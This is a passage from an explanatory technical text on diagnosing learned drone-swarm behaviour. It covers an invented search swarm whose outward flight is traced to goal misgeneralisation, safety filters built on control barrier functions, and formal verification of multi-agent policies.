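| 32 | under 0.1% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 99% |

If no agents are committed, the group drifts to a consensus, and chance determines whether it is right. If only one side has committed agents, everyone eventually joins that side. If both sides have them, neither side can convert the other's committed agents, so the disagreement lasts. Collapse therefore becomes rare and polarisation common as the group grows.

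The model's agreement with the experiment is only moderate evidence for the model, because the researchers chose some of its settings to match the general trends. With a fixed balance of evidence, the model's accuracy doesn't peak at a middle group size. It does so only when the researchers average over the balances they measured in the actual games, and the peak is at 32 agents rather than 16.

The model also shows why one agent matters less in a large group. In a group of 20 with 6 agents committed to the true belief and 3 to its rival, 6/9 of the group, or 67 per cent, will hold the true belief on average if the copying agents accept both beliefs equally readily. Committing one copying agent to the true belief raises this to 7/10, or 70 per cent. In a group of 200 with 60 and 30 committed agents, the same change raises it by only 0.4 percentage points, to 61/91.

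Changing ten agents in the group of 200 raises the figure to 70/100, the same as changing one agent in a group of 20. This calculation therefore doesn't explain why changing one-eighth of the agents had less effect in a group of 128 than in a group of 8. Small groups may be easier to change because they often have no agent committed to the rival belief, so new evidence can persuade every agent.

### What could apply to drones

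Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about deployed swarms of AI agents from the game. Drones with learned flight policies differ even more from the game's agents, which are language models that exchange written messages. Batra and colleagues' drones, for example, receive no reported beliefs to copy.

The model is more relevant to drones that share what they detect. Suppose a swarm must choose between two landing zones, one of which is blocked. Each drone sees part of the area and receives its neighbours' reports by radio. Drones with a decisive view might behave like committed agents, and the rest like copying agents. The chance that a swarm contains both kinds of decisive view depends only on its size and on how likely each view is, so the same calculation would apply to any policy. Engineers could also use the radio log to work out how quickly each drone's report could reach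 the others.

Other parts of the model would need changes. It pairs speakers and listeners at random from the whole group, but drones with short-range radios receive messages only from nearby drones, so different parts of a swarm could settle on different answers. A policy might also average the reports it receives instead of adopting one. The drones could then end up with a compromise, which a model with two beliefs can't represent.

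Engineers could test this in simulation by training several policies for the landing task with different seeds, then flying each in swarms of 8, 32 and 128 drones, enlarging the site with the swarm to keep the crowding the same. In some flights, they would give one-eighth of the drones a clear view of the right zone. They would compare each of these flights with one that had the same starting positions and wind but no added views, counting only the choices of the other drones. If the added views helped the other drones less as the swarm grew, the main result of the Flag Game would hold for this swarm too.

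A further test would keep the number of clear views fixed but give them to different drones. If the swarm's choice depended on which drones had the clear views, engineers would have good reason to look for influential individuals. If only the number of clear views mattered, they would do better to improve the drones' views in general or retrain the policy to weigh neighbours' reports differently.

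## When a cause counts as found

Investigators also disagree about when they can stop. Some accept an explanation once it fits the records. Others first want to be able to switch the behaviour on and off. A third group would rather limit what the swarm can do and leave its behaviour unexplained.

A plausible explanation is easy to produce, and after a crash that nobody can repeat, it may be the best available. Acting on it is risky, though. In the search example, mutual repulsion fits every field flight, so an engineer might believe it, halve the penalty for flying close to a neighbour and retrain the swarm. If repulsion wasn't the cause, the drones would still fly to the perimeter, and they might collide more often on the way.

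Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that explanations of a model must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation program trained on texts in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A unit in its network that becomes active for every doctor also becomes active for every man. The explanations "it detects doctors" and "it detects men" therefore fit equally well until someone tests the unit on a text with a man who isn't a doctor or a doctor who isn't a man. They add that changing a feature inside a network often affects several behaviours at once, or works on some inputs but not on similar ones.

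*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable. It distinguishes them from explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood." "The drones are guarding the perimeter" is also an explanation by purpose, and an engineer can't tell from it what to change.

### Four requirements

Engineers can treat a cause as found when their diagnosis meets four requirements:

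1. It reproduces the behaviour. When the engineers set up the claimed cause, the fault comes back.
2. It predicts a new case. The engineers write down what the swarm will do in conditions that nobody has tried, and then try them.
3. Removing the cause removes the behaviour, and the swarm still does its job.
4. It beats the rival explanations. For each rival, at least one test came out as the diagnosis predicted and not as the rival did.

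A true cause can fail the third requirement if a second cause can produce the behaviour by itself. The engineers would then have to remove both.

Records of past flights can't meet these requirements alone. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) repeats the statistician George Box's 1966 advice that finding out what happens when you interfere with a system requires interfering with it. The paper also warns that when a prediction fails, the explanation may be wrong, or the test may have changed something other than what its designers intended.

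### Ruling out hardware and radio faults

The search example and all the results that follow are invented. In their first review, the engineers found the right weights, accurate position data and commands that reached the motors unchanged. They established this through three comparisons using the flight logs, which record every observation the network received and every command it produced.

| Comparison | What a mismatch would suggest |
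|---|---|
| Logged observations with an independent record of the drones' positions | A faulty sensor, or late or lost radio messages |
| Logged commands with the commands the same weights give for the logged observations | Wrong weights or a fault in the onboard computer or its software |
| Logged commands with the drones' measured motion | A faulty motor, propeller or motor controller |

For the second comparison, the engineers replay the logged observations through the weights on a ground computer. The results won't match to the last digit, because computers round differently. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, which covers a competition for programs that try to prove that a neural network obeys a given rule or find an input that breaks it. They checked the inputs the programs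 found by rerunning the same networks with fixed software versions and allowing a tolerance of 0.0001 in the outputs. The drone engineers also choose a tolerance in advance, and they compare one control step at a time because, if the replayed commands steered a simulated drone, a tiny difference could grow over thousands of steps into a different flight.

All three comparisons match. The engineers then run the same weights in the simulator, with perfect sensors and radio and the pad at the centre. The simulated swarm leaves the same wedges, so the fault can occur without faulty hardware.

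Sometimes there is no independent record of where a drone was. In *Using reinforcement learning to autonomously identify the source of errors*, Utimula, Hayaschi and colleagues (2022) simulated a command base with three agents on a flat plane. The second agent's reported *y*-position never changes. Either its actuators can't move it in that direction, or its sensor can't register the movement. Ordering the agent to move doesn't reveal which fault it has, because the reading stays the same in both cases.

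The base therefore looks for the command *g* that maximises

*D*(*g*) = |*R*<sub>a</sub>(*g*) − *R*<sub>s</sub>(*g*)|

where *R*<sub>a</sub> and *R*<sub>s</sub> are the positions it expects to observe if the actuators or the sensor are at fault. Suppose another agent bumps the second one half a metre in the *y* direction. If the actuators are broken, the sensor reports half a metre. If the sensor is broken, it reports nothing, so *D* is 0.5. For almost every other command, *D* is zero.

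A search by gradual improvement gets no guidance when nearly every option scores zero, so Utimula and colleagues used reinforcement learning. It produced a plan that used the collision, although no rule had suggested one. The base carried out the plan, compared the outcome with both predictions and correctly identified the actuator fault. Across 50 training runs from scratch, 94 per cent of the resulting plans could distinguish the two faults. With a type of network that has memory, 78 per cent could.

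For real quadrotors, a deliberate collision would probably end the test. A gust from a fan or a neighbour's range sensor could distinguish the same two faults more gently.

### The neighbours, the boundary or the pad

With hardware ruled out, the search engineers have three explanations left. The drones may be moving away from one another, towards the boundary or away from the launch pad.

In the first test, one drone flies alone and goes to the perimeter every time, so repulsion isn't needed for outward flight. The empty neighbour entries in the drone's observation could have affected the result, so the next test keeps all eight drones in the air.

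Each drone's observation includes the position of the pad. The engineers launch the swarm in the simulator from the centre of a site 100 metres square and wait until the drones form a ring 10 metres from the pad. They then change only the pad position in the observation, moving it to the middle of the west edge, 50 metres from the real pad. In training, the drones often flew in the middle of a site with the pad at its edge, so the altered observation should resemble ones the network was trained on.

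The engineers write down their predictions first. If the drones fly away from the pad, all eight should turn to within 12 degrees of due east, which gives a polarisation of 0.99. If they are moving away from one another or towards the nearest boundary, they should continue outwards in all directions, and polarisation should stay near 0. The drones turn east, with a polarisation of 0.97. When the engineers change the reported position to the north edge, the drones turn south. (A response map would show whether this holds at other points of the site.)

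The engineers alter only the copy of the pad position that goes to the network. The hand-written software that brings the drones home also uses the pad position, so a false value there could have turned the drones by itself. Altering both copies would have been the kind of mistaken test that *What is causal about causal models and representations?* warns about.

The engineers now know what the flown policy responds to, but not how it learned to. They train ten policies with the pad at the edge, as before, and ten with the pad at a random position on each site. When launched from the centre, all ten policies in the first group leave wedges and none in the second group do. The second group still covers most of the site, averaging 94 per cent from a central pad and 95 per cent from the edge.

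Random pad positions also make the training more varied in general, and the variety alone might have helped. The engineers check this by training ten more policies with random wind and the pad at the edge, and all ten leave wedges.

The policy had learned to fly away from the pad, which makes this a case of goal misgeneralisation. The diagnosis explains the outward flight but not the circling that follows. The drones may circle because they learned to keep moving and stay inside the site, but the engineers haven't tested that.

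Each of the four views supplied part of the answer:

| View | What it supplied | Where it would have stopped alone |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | The outward pattern and the flight with one drone | The drones don't need neighbours to fly outwards, but they may be responding to the pad or the boundary |
| Recorded behaviour | The log replay, and the finding that wedges appear with a central pad and not with one at the edge | The pad's position matters, for an unknown reason |
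| Policy network | The test with a false pad position | The flown policy steers away from the pad, but nobody knows which part of training to change |
| Training | Retraining with random pad positions | The new swarm works, but nobody knows what the old one was responding to |

People who study movement could also have moved the real pad to separate its effect from the boundary's. But the drones take off from the pad, so they might still have been flying away from their starting point.

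Retraining with random pad positions on the first day would have fixed the swarm, but the fix alone would not have shown what the drones had learned, however obvious a suspect the pad was. Retraining would probably have removed the wedges even if the drones had been repelling one another, because it would have rewarded full coverage from the centre. Engineers can identify the gap in the training sites by retraining, and can use the false pad position to identify what the drones learned because of that gap. With both results, they can also predict that the old policy will miss ground wherever the pad is well inside the site.

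### Limiting behaviour without explaining it

The search swarm's engineers needed thirty training runs to establish the cause of one fault, and meanwhile the swarm had to stay on the ground or keep missing parts of the site. People who prefer to limit behaviour would put that effort into a safety filter, a program that checks each command before the drone carries it out. A filter works from the first flight and corrects unsafe commands whatever their cause.

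A common type uses a control barrier function, a number *h* that stays at or above zero while the drones are safe. For two drones, *h* can be the distance between them minus the distance they have to keep. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, describe a filter that takes the commands from all the drones and finds the closest set of commands for which

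rate of change of *h* ≥ −*αh*

holds for every pair of drones and for every obstacle and wall. Suppose *α* is 2 per second and two drones have half a metre to spare. The gap may then shrink by at most 1 metre per second. If the policy's commands would close it at 3 metres per second, the filter slows the drones to 1. When they have a quarter of a metre to spare, the limit is half a metre per second, and it falls to zero at the required distance. If the policy's own commands already meet every condition, the filter leaves them alone.

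The number of conditions grows with the number of pairs of agents, from 3 pairs in a team of three to 190 in a team of twenty. In Gadipudi and colleagues' simulations, the calculation took 0.3 milliseconds for three agents and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, the latter being a third of the time between commands. The calculation also requires every agent's state and intended command in one place.

In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026), all 720 runs without a filter ended with collisions. With the filter on, none did, but formations took 14 to 23 per cent longer to assemble. Across all experiments with the paper's own controller, drones overlapped slightly in 5 of 21,088 runs. Four of these were jams in swarms of 150 or 300 drones, where the filter repeatedly found no safe command and chose the least bad one. In the fifth, with 34 drones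 and very noisy data, a replay showed that the filter had run out of safe commands exactly when the drones overlapped. The paper calls a filter that is safe even in jams an open problem.

A filter can also hide what a policy has failed to learn. Gadipudi and colleagues trained a team of three using a standard algorithm and a filter. When they removed the filter, the team collided in 98 per cent of episodes. During training, the filter had replaced unsafe commands with safe ones, so issuing unsafe commands had still led to good results. Engineers who fly with a filter should therefore log every correction it makes and test the policy without it in simulation. Otherwise, a learned fault could go unnoticed until a jam or a radio failure disables the filter.

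Gadipudi and colleagues' own method trains the policy to imitate the filter, including in artificial near-collisions. With local observations and no filter, these policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes. A policy trained with three agents had no collisions in teams of up to eight, and it collided in 3.3 per cent of episodes with randomly arranged teams of twenty. In 17 of 18 flights with three or five Crazyflies, every drone reached its goal without contact.

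The researchers also prove that if the policy's commands never break the condition on *h* by more than *ν*, then *h* never falls below −*ν*/*α*. With *ν* at 0.1 metres per second and *α* at 2, the drones can come at most 5 centimetres closer than they should. The proof doesn't explain why the policy breaks the condition. It applies only to agents that can change velocity instantly, and for agents with momentum the researchers rely on tests.

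### Proving properties of a swarm

Formal verification aims to prove that a policy has a property for every observation in a range, whereas a test tries only some of them. Suppose a network calculates *h* = max(0, 2*o*<sub>1</sub> − *o*<sub>2</sub>) and commands a forward acceleration of 0.2 − *h*. If *o*<sub>1</sub> is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *o*<sub>2</sub> is between 0.1 and 0.3, then *h* must be between 0.5 and 1.1, and the acceleration between −0.9 and −0.3. The drone therefore brakes for all of the infinitely many observations in that range.

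In larger networks, limits calculated this way become too loose to be useful, so the program splits the range into smaller pieces and tries again. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Programs can still handle some large networks. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its quadrotor benchmark had only 275 parameters and 6 inputs, but the task was of a harder kind, checking whether a controller keeps a simplified quadrotor stable over time.

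A drone's network may have only a thousand parameters, but its behaviour over a whole flight is still hard to verify. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass a check at every step and still end in an accident, because small errors add up. A proof about the whole flight therefore has to follow the policy and its surroundings through many steps. The number of possible joint situations also grows exponentially with the number of agents, which Marzari and colleagues list as an open challenge.

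The solved cases are small. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) checked teams of two and four simulated agents that had to reach landmarks. Each agent had a network of two eight-unit layers. The longest checks covered 9 time steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. A drone that makes 100 decisions a second takes 9 steps in less than a tenth of a second. They also prove that no method can settle every question about behaviour over unlimited time. Their agents have memory, which makes verification harder. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that existing methods can't verify policies with memory effectively.

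In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) simplify the problem enough to analyse teams of up to seven drones. Their simulated drones move between the cells of a 20 × 20 grid and exchange messages while hunting for three targets. Farooq and Iqbal train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, to copy each drone's network. In teams of five, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9 per cent of the time. A program then calculates the probability of different outcomes for the trees. To limit the work, it calculates the collision risk for each pair of drones and adds the results. The calculations took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven. Beyond seven or eight drones, Farooq and Iqbal expect to need to split the team into groups.

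The team of five met all five safety requirements, with a collision risk of 0.3 per cent against a limit of 1 per cent. But its chance of capturing every target in time was only 43.8 per cent, below the required 50 per cent.

These results apply to the trees. In the worst case, any step where tree and network disagree could lead to a collision. Over 200 steps, this gives an upper limit of 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Farooq and Iqbal instead ran the networks themselves in 10,000 simulated episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2 per cent, which is good evidence but not proof.

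The calculation also assumes that the drones start at random places on the grid. Farooq and Iqbal warn that clustered starts could give different results, and a search swarm that takes off from a single pad starts in a cluster. Their program can repeat the calculation for other starting positions on request.

### What a filter or a diagnosis leaves open

The search drones kept their distance from one another and stayed inside the site, so a collision filter would have passed every command that produced the wedges. Adding a condition on coverage would be difficult, because a filter checks one command at a time and no single command leaves a wedge. The filter would have to work out where each drone should search, which would mean planning the search itself. Gadipudi and colleagues' experiments show that a team can fail at its task even when a filter keeps it safe. Among four obstacles, teams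 of three trained with a rival method reached few or none of their goals with the filter on.

Verification can in principle check task performance as well as safety, as the missed targets in Farooq and Iqbal's results show. Trying to prove that the search swarm meets a coverage requirement from any pad position might have produced the central pad as a counterexample, but the engineers would still have had to find out why coverage failed from there.

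A diagnosis that meets all four requirements establishes the cause of one fault but doesn't rule out others. The retrained search swarm has new weights and was still trained only on square sites, so it may have learned another habit that works on squares and fails in a long, narrow valley. None of the tests would reveal this, because the engineers chose each one to explain the wedges.

Some programs search for every observation that makes a network choose an unsafe action. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact search took 6,352 seconds on one small benchmark, while an approximate one found about 90 per cent of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds. Even a complete search covers only actions that engineers have defined as unsafe, which probably would not have included flying to the perimeter.
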